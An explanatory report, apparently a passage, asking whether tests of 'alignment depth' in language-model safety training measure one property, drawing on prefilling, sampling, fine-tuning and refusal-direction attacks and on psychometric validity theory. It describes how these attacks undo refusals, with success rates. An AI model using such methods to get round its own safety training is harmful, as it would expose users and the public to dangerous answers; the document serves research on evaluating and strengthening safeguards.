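# Is alignment depth a single property? How far tests of safety training agree

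## The claim that safety training is only a few tokens deep

Alignment depth is how firmly a language model's safety training holds under interventions that steer the model away from its usual refusal. The idea comes from research on why a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in ordinary use will often answer it after a small intervention. Researchers call safety training shallow if a small intervention undoes it and deep if it survives. They test this with several kinds of intervention, and nobody has settled whether these tests all measure the same property of a model.

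A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Everything the model has already written therefore affects what it writes next.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This base model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and the result is called the aligned model. This training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with methods that train it on preferences between answers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct prompting means giving the aligned model a harmful request unchanged.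 A jailbreak is any technique that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse under direct prompting.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge, normally another language model, scores as answered harmfully under a given attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which started the discussion of depth, used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as harmful, so a half-useful answer scored the same as a refusal. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) took the lower score of two judge models and counted an attack as successful on a request if any one of five variants succeeded. The ASRs in the two papers therefore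 measure different quantities.

### The refusal shortcut

Qi and colleagues claimed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's output. They posted the preprint in June 2024 and published a revised version, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They define shallow safety alignment as training that adapts the base model's output probabilities "only over the very first few output tokens to induce a basic refusal response".

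Qi and colleagues first observed that refusals usually open with the same few phrases. On HEx-PHI, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then took the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, forced their answers to start with such a phrase, and let the models write the rest.

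| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest refusal opening, the Gemma base model did slightly better than the aligned Gemma did without one (2.1%). In ordinary writing, people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply, and the base model learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore succeed easily by teaching the model the opening and relying on what it learned in pretraining for the rest.

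To test whether safety training uses this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models at each token position. They paired the 330 requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in each answer, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues note that this shows that the models differ, but not which one is safer.

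In an extreme case, safety training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is zero, so the model would look perfectly safe under direct prompting. If someone supplied the first token, however, the model would complete the harmful answer every time.

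Qi and colleagues point to the training data to explain why safety training stays shallow. People who write example refusals do not start by helping and then change their minds, so supervised training contains no examples of recovery from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical argument that the tokens after a refusal's opening teach the model little because the base model already predicts them well. If the base model gives every later token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions (roughly, how much they respond to a change in the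 weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that caps how strongly the model's raw scores depend on its weights. The learning signal from everything after the opening therefore shrinks as ε does.

The theorem is less informative when applied to real models. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they rise steeply after the first positions, as the argument requires, but level off well below 1. They consider values around 0.5 already high for open-ended text. At ε = 0.5, the bound equals C, which holds for any distribution. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect the early tokens to dominate, but not an estimate of how much.

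### One cause for four weaknesses

Qi and colleagues wanted to use the shortcut to explain more than how refusals look. By 2024 researchers knew of several ways to break aligned models that seemed unrelated, and the paper's main contribution was to trace them to this common source.

1. A refusal opening is enough to make even a base model mostly safe, so safety training can succeed by changing only the first few output tokens.
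2. Current aligned models have taken this shortcut. Past the opening of a harmful answer, their next-token probabilities stay close to the base model's.
3. Anything that carries such a model past its refusal opening therefore leaves it to continue much as the base model would.
4. Prefilling, adversarial suffixes, changed decoding and fine-tuning all carry the model past its refusal opening.
5. So these weaknesses share a source, and safety training that reached further into the answer should reduce all of them.

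The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and some parts of that premise are better supported than others. Prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of the answer in advance, tests it directly. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from zero to 42.1%. It reached 57.0% with 40 tokens and fell back to 47.9% with 160. This plateau counts slightly against the second premise. If safety training had changed nothing past the opening tokens, a long harmful prefix should make the model behave much like the base model, so a rate that levels off around one half suggests that some safety training reaches later tokens. It suggests this only tentatively without the base model's rate from the same prefixes, and the strict judge lowers every figure.

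An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to the request. The search usually maximises the probability that the answer will open affirmatively, because that target is easy to optimise. Qi and colleagues take the attack's success as a sign that only a refusal in the opening prevents a harmful answer. They reason that attacks using unusual sampling settings work because, over many samples, some answers will by chance not open with a refusal. Both accounts are plausible, but Qi and colleagues did not test them with the token-by-token measurements they made elsewhere. The support is mostly indirect, from an experiment in which they deepened one model's safety training and attacked it again.

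Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates of the weights), 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar but smaller effect. Ten steps on a dataset of database queries raised ASR to 13.6%, and ten on a set of dialogue summaries raised it to 22.1%. After more than 600 steps on each, ASR was only 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that the aligned model had grown overconfident in stock cheerful openings, which these datasets lack, and that correcting those openings also disrupted its refusals.

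A modified training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the aligned model's, and constrained later tokens only loosely, cut the attack success rate (ASR) after harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. With a loose constraint at every position, the ASR was 86.2%. This experiment is better evidence than the gradient plots because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. However, no comparison run tightly constrained only the later tokens, so the results don't show whether the early positions are special or whether a tight constraint elsewhere would work as well.

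The claim became stronger between versions. The preprint's heading says that shallow alignment "may be a source of many safety vulnerabilities", and its abstract says that the findings help explain them. The conference version's abstract says that shallow alignment "universally contributes" to these vulnerabilities, though the body still says that the explanation does not cover all of them. The narrower reading fits the evidence better. Both models fail under several kinds of pressure, and a single shortcut could well be the cause. But this does not show that a model that does worse than its peers under one kind of pressure will also do worse under the others, and two model families are too few to tell.

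Both models, Llama 2 and Gemma, are also old. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Google released the first Gemma models in 2024. Neither writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as many newer models do. Qi and colleagues chose them because their safety training was the closest available to that of leading proprietary systems, which was a fair judgement at the time. Later papers often repeat the finding as a current fact about language models in general. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) calls the safety alignment of current models "known to be shallow", citing the 2024 result.

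### Four families of test

The prefilling test fixes the first k tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In symbols, with x the request and ŷ₁…ŷₖ the fixed tokens, the first token the model generates is drawn from P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ) instead of P(· | x). The tester varies k or the content of the prefix and records whether the model goes back to refusing or continues the answer, usually as an ASR. The content of the prefix matters a great deal. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefix on 50 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from six providers. Across six recent large models, a generic affirmative opening succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, and the most effective kind on 73.7%. An attacker who could choose from all 23 kinds succeeded almost every time on nearly all models. The position of the prefix also matters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B,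 which reasons before it answers, had an ASR of 25% when the prefix opened its reasoning and at least 99% when the prefix opened its final answer after an empty reasoning stage. A prefilling score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prefix was used and where it was placed.

Access to this test has narrowed. It requires control over the start of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, and Anthropic once offered it to customers of its closed models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained how to use it for formatting and role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefilled answers, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of software for AI agents. Some other providers still allow prefilling.

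A decoding test leaves the request and the answer's opening unchanged and varies how tokens are drawn. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities; top-k restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens; top-p restricts it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Qi and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that tries 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 of top-p, draws an answer at each setting, and keeps the worst. Llama-2-7B-Chat then had an ASR of 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on another set of requests. Part of any such figure comes from asking many times. As a baseline for their prefilling study, Struppek and colleagues put each request to the models 115 times at default settings, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. A variant of the decoding test measures the probability of harmful continuations directly instead of sampling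 answers, so it needs access to token probabilities. The sampling version needs only adjustable settings, but these are being removed from some closed models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

A fine-tuning test changes the model's weights. The tester trains the aligned model further on harmful or harmless data and measures how much refusal is left, either as a difference in ASR or as the number of steps until refusal collapses. This requires access to the weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service. How fragile a model looks can depend on the data used. In Qi and colleagues' runs, the two aligned models looked about equally fragile after training on 100 harmful examples, with ASRs of 88.9% for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma. Gemma looked much sturdier after training on the harmless dialogue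 summaries, which raised its ASR only from 1.8% to 2.0%, compared with a rise from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because Gemma was trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate.

The remaining family, representation-based measures, uses the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces at every token. A tester can read them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell, say, harmful requests from harmless ones, or can change them and watch the output. A common way to change them is to add or remove a vector called the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find it, using a method from earlier work. The tester averages the activations over harmful prompts and subtracts their average over harmless prompts, which gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position.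 The tester then picks the candidate that best makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations and stops it refusing harmful ones when removed. Removal subtracts from each activation h its component along the direction: h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. The tester records the probe's accuracy, or the ASR after removal. These measures require the weights and the ability to intervene while the model runs, so only the developer can use them on a closed model.

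In this report, these families exclude adversarial suffixes and the many jailbreaks that rewrite the request, which are among the outcomes that a measure of depth should predict.

### What "depth" refers to

Most papers in this literature measure depth in output tokens, but they don't all define it the same way. For Qi and colleagues, a model is deep if it can still recover after many harmful tokens. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines "safety depth" as the position in the output at which the training examples have the model refuse. The trainer therefore chooses this depth before anyone can measure it in a finished model.

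Their framework treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states are refusals. Fine-tuning nudges the probabilities so that a refusal state leads more and more surely back to itself, and each nudge is smaller than the last by a factor γ. A refusal state counts as δ-absorbing once its probability of staying put is within δ of one. Kao and colleagues derive how many training steps T this takes:

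T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the answer is 65 steps. The largest safety depth is then the latest refusal position that becomes absorbing, given enough steps and a high enough learning rate. However, the formulas don't make a late position harder to secure than an early one, because the position enters only as a label on the state. The experiments are also small. On Gemma 2B, with a one-billion-parameter model as judge, ordinary shallow training scored 0.42 for safety, training with deeper refusals scored 0.46, and the paper's own method of rotating the phrases in the training examples scored 0.61. The paper also argues that a larger ensemble of models can make up for shallower alignment in each. The conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, keeps that argument and reports gains from the rotation method on six models.

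Kao and colleagues also assume that a model which has begun to refuse will keep refusing, but Lyu and colleagues have evidence against this. When they inserted a short harmful span at a random point inside a refusal, the model could go on to answer harmfully, even after a long stretch of refusing. They argue that what matters is whether a model can break off a harmful continuation wherever it starts, and that depth is "not the full primitive". Counting from the first token also makes little sense for a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, like the one *ShallowDefend* describes. That model diverges from an unaligned counterpart throughout the assessment, most of all near the token that announces the decision, and hardly at all afterwards.

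Depth can also mean resistance to changes in the weights, measured most naturally in gradient steps or training examples. Qi and colleagues write in an appendix that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional" and name the retention of safety after adaptation as another dimension. They mention work on a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights within which small random changes leave its safety intact and beyond which it abruptly fails. The width of this basin is a sort of depth, but there is no obvious way to convert it into tokens.

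Depth can also describe a model's internal processing. Xie and colleagues distinguish token depth, how far into an answer refusal holds, from layer depth, how far through the network's layers it holds. Their training method removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) locates safety in the hidden states during generation. Its method inserts the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text along a linear boundary, and the signal strengthens as the answer grows. The signal is much less clear at the answer's own tokens. If that is right, a model can have shallow token depth, continuing a harmful answer once it has started, even though its activations still indicate that the answer is harmful.

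## What it would take for depth to be one property

A model may continue a harmful answer in a prefilling test while a probe still detects the harm in its activations. Its alignment then looks shallow on the first test and deep on the second. One of the measurements may be poor, or "depth" may cover two properties. Psychologists met the same problem with traits such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In the 1950s they worked out what evidence would justify treating several tests as measurements of one trait.

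*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Applied to language models, this definition makes alignment depth a construct if every model has some unobserved amount of it and that amount is reflected in the model's scores.

In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1, with zero for no relation.) The figure needs no interpretation as a measure of how well the questionnaire predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, because the questionnaire might measure academic ambition instead. The evidence is stronger if the scores also rise with friends'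 ratings of tenseness, and stronger still if they have almost no relation to social class or career aims, since ambition presumably would be related to both.

On this view, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, so people who accept different laws cannot settle a dispute with the same data. Suppose one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Researchers who measure depth in output tokens and those who measure it in gradient steps face much the same problem.

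### Four kinds of validity

Convergent validity is agreement among different measures of the same supposed construct. Reliability is agreement between two measurements made in nearly the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place both on one scale, based on how similar the methods are. Running one prefilling test twice with fresh random samples checks its reliability. Comparing a five-token prefix with a 40-token prefix is still close to a reliability check. Comparing prefilling with fine-tuning checks convergent validity, because the two procedures have little in common.

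Discriminant validity is low agreement between measures of constructs that should differ. Depth should differ from general capability and from mere readiness to refuse. A model that refused nearly every request, harmful or not, might do well on several depth tests for that reason alone.

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome that matters and that nobody used to build the measure. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer is interested in how well a worker manipulates blocks only because the block test may predict something the employer cares about. For depth, the outcome might be resistance to jailbreaks that rewrite the request, or how much the model still refuses after a customer fine-tunes it. Prefilling is an awkward case because it is both a test of depth and a real attack on open-weight models. Anyone worried about that attack can measure it directly, without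 a construct.

Incremental validity, which neither paper defines, is what a measure adds to a forecast beyond a simpler measure that is already available. Direct prompting is a simpler measure than a depth test and is easy to run. If a depth test forecasts jailbreak resistance only because it repeats what direct prompting already shows, it has predictive validity but no incremental validity.

Campbell and Fiske's main contribution was a way to check convergence and discrimination together. They argue that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, so two scores can agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of the smallest matrices they reprint comes from a study of 166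 people by the psychologist G. D. Mayo, with reliabilities in brackets where Mayo reported them.

| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peer rating | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peer rating | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | 0.46 | 0.29 | | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |

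Peer ratings of intelligence correlate at 0.46 with objectively measured intelligence, but they correlate just as well with objectively measured effort. Peer ratings of intelligence and effort also correlate at 0.66 with each other, although the objective measures of the two traits hardly correlate at all. The peer ratings probably reflected, in part, a general good impression.

Campbell and Fiske ask that correlations between measures of the same trait be clearly above zero. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, both when the methods differ and, ideally, when the method is the same. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever method is used. Most of the data they collected did not meet these criteria. In a study of rats, the scores depended more on the apparatus than on the drive being measured. Hunger and thirst, both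 measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, while hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48.

Depth tests that use only harmful requests cover one trait in such a table. To add a second trait, a tester would apply the same interventions to something other than safety. The tester could prefill the start of a wrong arithmetic solution and see whether the model corrects itself, or fine-tune away a harmless formatting habit and count the steps. If recovery from harmful prefixes correlated more strongly with recovery from wrong arithmetic than with any other safety test, the prefilling score would mostly reflect how a model treats text it has already written. Tests that share a judge model or a set of requests also share part of their method, which can inflate their agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong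 and colleagues, 2026) adapted this framework to 56 AI benchmarks.

Correlations also put a rough upper limit on how much of a score can reflect depth. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the test's scores reflects something other than creativity. The same would hold for a prefilling score that correlated at 0.40 with general capability, if depth is defined to exclude capability.

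### A cause or an index

High correlations among depth tests would not show whether depth causes the scores or only summarizes them. Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology, call a measurement reflective if the property causes the scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings. They call it formative if the property only summarizes them, as socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and similar facts. A pay rise raises someone's status, but the status did not cause the pay rise.

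If depth is a cause, the tests are interchangeable apart from noise and differences in sensitivity, so dropping one doesn't change what is being measured. Dropping the fine-tuning test does change what "depth" means if depth is an index. The parts of an index don't have to correlate. Income and education would both count towards status even in a country where they were unrelated. Low correlations between depth tests are therefore evidence against a common cause but no objection to an index. A company choosing a model might reasonably want one figure that adds up resistance to four interventions, but it would have to justify the weights, and the figure could not explain why a model failed.

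Statistics alone will not show whether depth is a single property underlying the scores. Principal component analysis, a common technique for condensing many scores, finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. Borsboom (2006) points out that such a component is calculated from the scores, much as a simple total is, so finding one is no evidence of an underlying cause. Factor analysis assumes a cause, but the correlations don't show what kind, because a single graded property and a division of models into two types can produce exactly the same correlations. For example, if half the models in a sample went through an older style of safety training and half through a newer one, they could easily appear to differ along a single dimension of depth.

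Experiments are more informative, because changing a common cause should change the results of every test that reflects it. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching for mental tests: if it improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the test measures something real about intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. Training a model on prefilled examples is coaching in this sense, so a better prefilling score afterwards shows little about depth unless other tests improve too.

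### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Write X for a model's resistance on a test, with i for the model and j for the test:

Xᵢⱼ = mⱼ + aⱼDᵢ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here mⱼ is the average resistance of all models on test j, and Dᵢ is how far model i's depth lies above or below the average. The coefficient aⱼ is how strongly the test reflects depth, sᵢⱼ is the model's lasting strength or weakness on this test alone, and eᵢⱼ is noise. If depth is one property, the s terms are negligible. If the tests measure several independent properties, there is no common D, and the s terms account for all the differences between models on a test apart from noise. Both could also matter, in which case each test reflects partly a shared property and partly something specific to that test.

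| Hypothesis | Rankings of models | Training that improves one test | Forecasting a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | Agree as closely as noise allows | Improves the others too, unless it only coaches the test | Any good test works, and a second adds little |
| Several independent properties | Agree only through shared judges, requests or capability | Leaves the others about where they were | Only a test that resembles the attack works |
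| A shared part plus specific parts | Agree moderately, and more closely for similar tests | Improves the others by less | A combination of tests does better than one |

The hypothesis of one property and the hypothesis of a shared part both predict positive correlations, so finding one doesn't favor either. They differ on whether the differences that the correlation leaves unexplained will repeat. Suppose a model does worse under prefilling than its other scores suggest. If it does so again when someone reruns the test with fresh samples and new requests, the gap is specific to prefilling, and if the gap disappears, it was noise. Running each test once isn't enough to distinguish a specific gap from noise, and neither can be detected with a test on which nearly every model scores at the minimum or maximum.

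Weak agreement also has several possible explanations, of which Campbell and Fiske list three: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is "not a functional unity". Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to respond by splitting a concept in two, for example into two types of anxiety. But they require fresh data to test the split, because a split chosen to fit the first sample is bound to fit it. Anyone who divides depth into token depth and weight depth after seeing two tests disagree would likewise need to test that division on other models.

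### How much agreement a few models can show

Studies that compare rankings usually report Spearman's rho. For n models with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose a prefilling test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a fine-tuning test ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The differences are −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. So ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which sounds like strong agreement.

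Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. If the two tests were unrelated, every order would be equally likely. Eight of the orders agree at least this well with the first ranking, and another eight disagree at least as strongly, so the exact two-sided p-value is 16/120, or about 0.13. Swapping only one neighbouring pair gives a rho of 0.9 and a p-value of 0.083. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal gives a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With ten models, a rho of about 0.65 is enough.

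This doesn't show that the tests disagree, because results from only five models are compatible with both close agreement and almost none. Several models fine-tuned from the same base are not independent cases, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. The choice of coefficient also matters. Kendall's tau, unlike rho, counts pairs of models. In the same example, the two rankings order eight of the ten pairs alike and two differently, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A tau of 0.6 in one paper and a rho of 0.8 in another can therefore describe identical data.

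### How two accurate tests can reverse

Noise can make rankings differ, but two perfectly accurate tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose that to give a harmful answer, a model must first begin to comply and then continue instead of stopping. Model A almost never begins but rarely stops once it has, while Model B begins more often but usually stops.

| | Model A | Model B |
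|---|---|---|
| Probability of beginning to comply | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of continuing harmfully after that | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harm in one sample | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| Harm at least once in 100 samples | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Harm after a prefilled harmful opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability p that one sample is harmful is the product of the probabilities of the two stages. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is more than four times as high for model B as for model A. Prefilling supplies the first stage, so only the second matters, and model A fails nine times as often as model B. Under direct prompting, one sample for each of 330 requests would produce on average 0.3 harmful answers from model A and 1.7 from model B, so most testers would report both models as safe.

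If depth means recovering from a harmful opening, model B is the deeper model, but someone who simply keeps asking will break it sooner.

The example simplifies by treating every request alike, holding the sampling settings fixed, and assuming that a model reacts to a forced opening as it would to one it wrote itself. But the reversal requires only that models differ in both stages and that the tests weight the stages differently, which seems likely for real tests. Fine-tuning tests could give either ranking. If fine-tuning made both models begin complying every time, model A would look worse, as it does under prefilling. But the number of steps needed to reach that point might depend on how rarely each model began complying before fine-tuning.

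A moderate correlation between tests is hard to interpret, because the tests can overlap in what they measure even if no single depth underlies them. In the same set-up, suppose that many models have unrelated chances of beginning and of continuing, each spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the ranges in the table. The correlation between the logarithms of the one-sample and prefilling scores would still be about 0.5, because both scores depend on the chance of continuing.

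### From a common cause to a common ranking

If prefilling, adversarial suffixes, changed decoding and fine-tuning all exploit one shortcut, that would explain why aligned models fail in all four ways, but it would not imply that a model that fails badly in one way will fail badly in the others. In the equation above, a shortcut that every model shares to the same extent lowers the average mⱼ on every test. Correlations across models depend only on differences from those averages, so the shortcut does not affect them.

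Epidemiologists know this problem. If everyone in a town smoked twenty cigarettes a day, smoking would cause most of its lung cancer but would not explain why some residents got it and others did not. A study of that town alone would find that other things, such as inherited susceptibility, accounted for the differences. To see the effect of smoking, researchers would have to compare the town with one where people smoked less, or persuade some residents to stop.

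A common cause would lead the tests to rank models similarly only if models differ in how far their safety training relies on the shortcut, and if these differences outweigh whatever is specific to each test. Both conditions could hold, but evidence that all current models are shallow supports neither. It may even count against the first, since the more uniformly shallow the models are, the less their depth can vary. Low correlations between tests are therefore compatible with the unifying argument.

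Strong correlations between the tests would not establish that depth is a single property either. Some developers spend more on safety than others, and a developer with a large budget might train separately against prefilling, jailbreaks and the effects of fine-tuning. Its models would then rank high on every test, and the tests would correlate strongly because of the budget. But strengthening one of these defences would not strengthen the others, which we would expect it to do if depth were a single property.

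### Across models, prompts and versions

"The tests agree" can also mean that, within one model, the requests that get a harmful answer under prefilling also tend to get one under changed decoding. Tests can agree about requests in this way while disagreeing about models, or the reverse. In this invented example, each cell gives the attack success rate over repeated attempts, first under prefilling and then under changed decoding.

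| | Mild request (%) | Moderate request (%) | Severe request (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30, 70 | 20, 60 | 10, 50 | 20, 60 |
| Model Y | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 30, 30 | 40, 40 |
| Model Z | 70, 30 | 60, 20 | 50, 10 | 60, 20 |

Within each model, both tests rank the requests in the same order, so rho is 1. Across the models' averages, rho is -1. Pooling all nine pairs of figures would give an ordinary correlation of -0.6, which describes neither relation. The tests may agree across prompts only because models answer mild requests more readily in both. Using thousands of prompts makes the estimate of that agreement precise, but the comparison between models still has only one data point per model.

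The remaining comparison is between versions of one model before and after some change in training. Psychometricians have argued over whether differences between individuals reveal anything about causes within an individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses a claim from an earlier paper Borsboom co-wrote, that an unobserved variable may cause differences between people's scores while having no causal role inside any one person. Weinberger objected that if such a variable is a cause, it must act within the person. Borsboom credits the objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind models that use such variables.

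Researchers on language models can test those assumptions more easily than psychologists can. They can copy a model, retrain the copy to change one thing, and run every test on both. If deepening one model's training improves all its scores, something in that model links the tests. Researchers would need to test a sample of models to learn whether the same thing explains why two companies' models differ.

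### Ranking models and bounding the worst case

Someone choosing between two models needs to know which is more resistant, but someone deciding whether to release either one needs an upper bound on the harm it could do under attacks that people will actually try. A test can work well for the first decision and still be useless for the second. If three models had attack success rates of 5%, 10% and 20% with a generic prefix and 95%, 97% and 99% with the most effective one, the generic prefix would rank them correctly but badly understate the danger of all three.

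Attackers can also combine interventions and try again. Model B in the two-stage example resists a prefilled opening 90% of the time. After 44 independent attempts with the same prefix, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%. Model A reaches 99% after two attempts. Ranking B above A is correct, and the difference may matter to a defender who can limit attempts, but 44 attempts are easy to make on an open-weight model.

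The success rate of any one attack is a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve. No collection of such tests gives an upper limit, however closely their rankings agree. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks specified in advance and 79% used pass–fail proportions as their main or only measure. They warn against reading such proportions as probabilities of harm in use. Tests that disagree can be more useful for bounding the worst case than tests that agree, because each may expose a weakness that the others miss. For the same purpose, a model's highest failure rate on any of the tests is a better guide to how vulnerable it is than its average.

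## Whether different attacks share a common factor

If alignment depth is one property, a model that resists one attack better than its peers should resist the others better too. Testing this requires running many attacks on the same models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 attacks on 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacks include fine-tuning and disturbing internal activations, but not the other two families of depth test, prefilling the answer and varying the sampling. The main experiment also measured recovered knowledge instead of lost refusals, so its results apply to depth only by analogy.

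The 65 models came from machine unlearning, a kind of training that tries to remove specific knowledge and leave the rest intact. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove biology knowledge that someone could misuse, and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at successive points in training) for each method. They added one public model that another team had trained with TAR, one of the eight methods. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 70% correctly. The best checkpoint of each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the score expected from guessing.

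An attack succeeded to the extent that it restored this accuracy. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Two used the model's gradients to search for an effective string, two searched without gradients, and the researchers wrote the fifth by hand. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. One perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens (an embedding-space attack), one perturbed the activations at a hidden layer, and one deleted some of the weights (pruning). The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Che and colleagues call the last two adversarial fine-tuning. One of them updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

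### Reducing 11 attacks to three components

The results form a table with one row per model and one column per attack, and each entry is a rise in accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the columns into fewer variables.

1. Subtract each column's average, so that an entry shows whether a model gained more or less than the others under that attack.
2. Find the weights for the attacks, with squares adding up to one, that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible across models. This is the first component.
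3. Find the weights, at right angles to the first set, that capture the most of what is left. Repeat until nothing remains.
4. Divide each component's variance by the total variance of all the columns.

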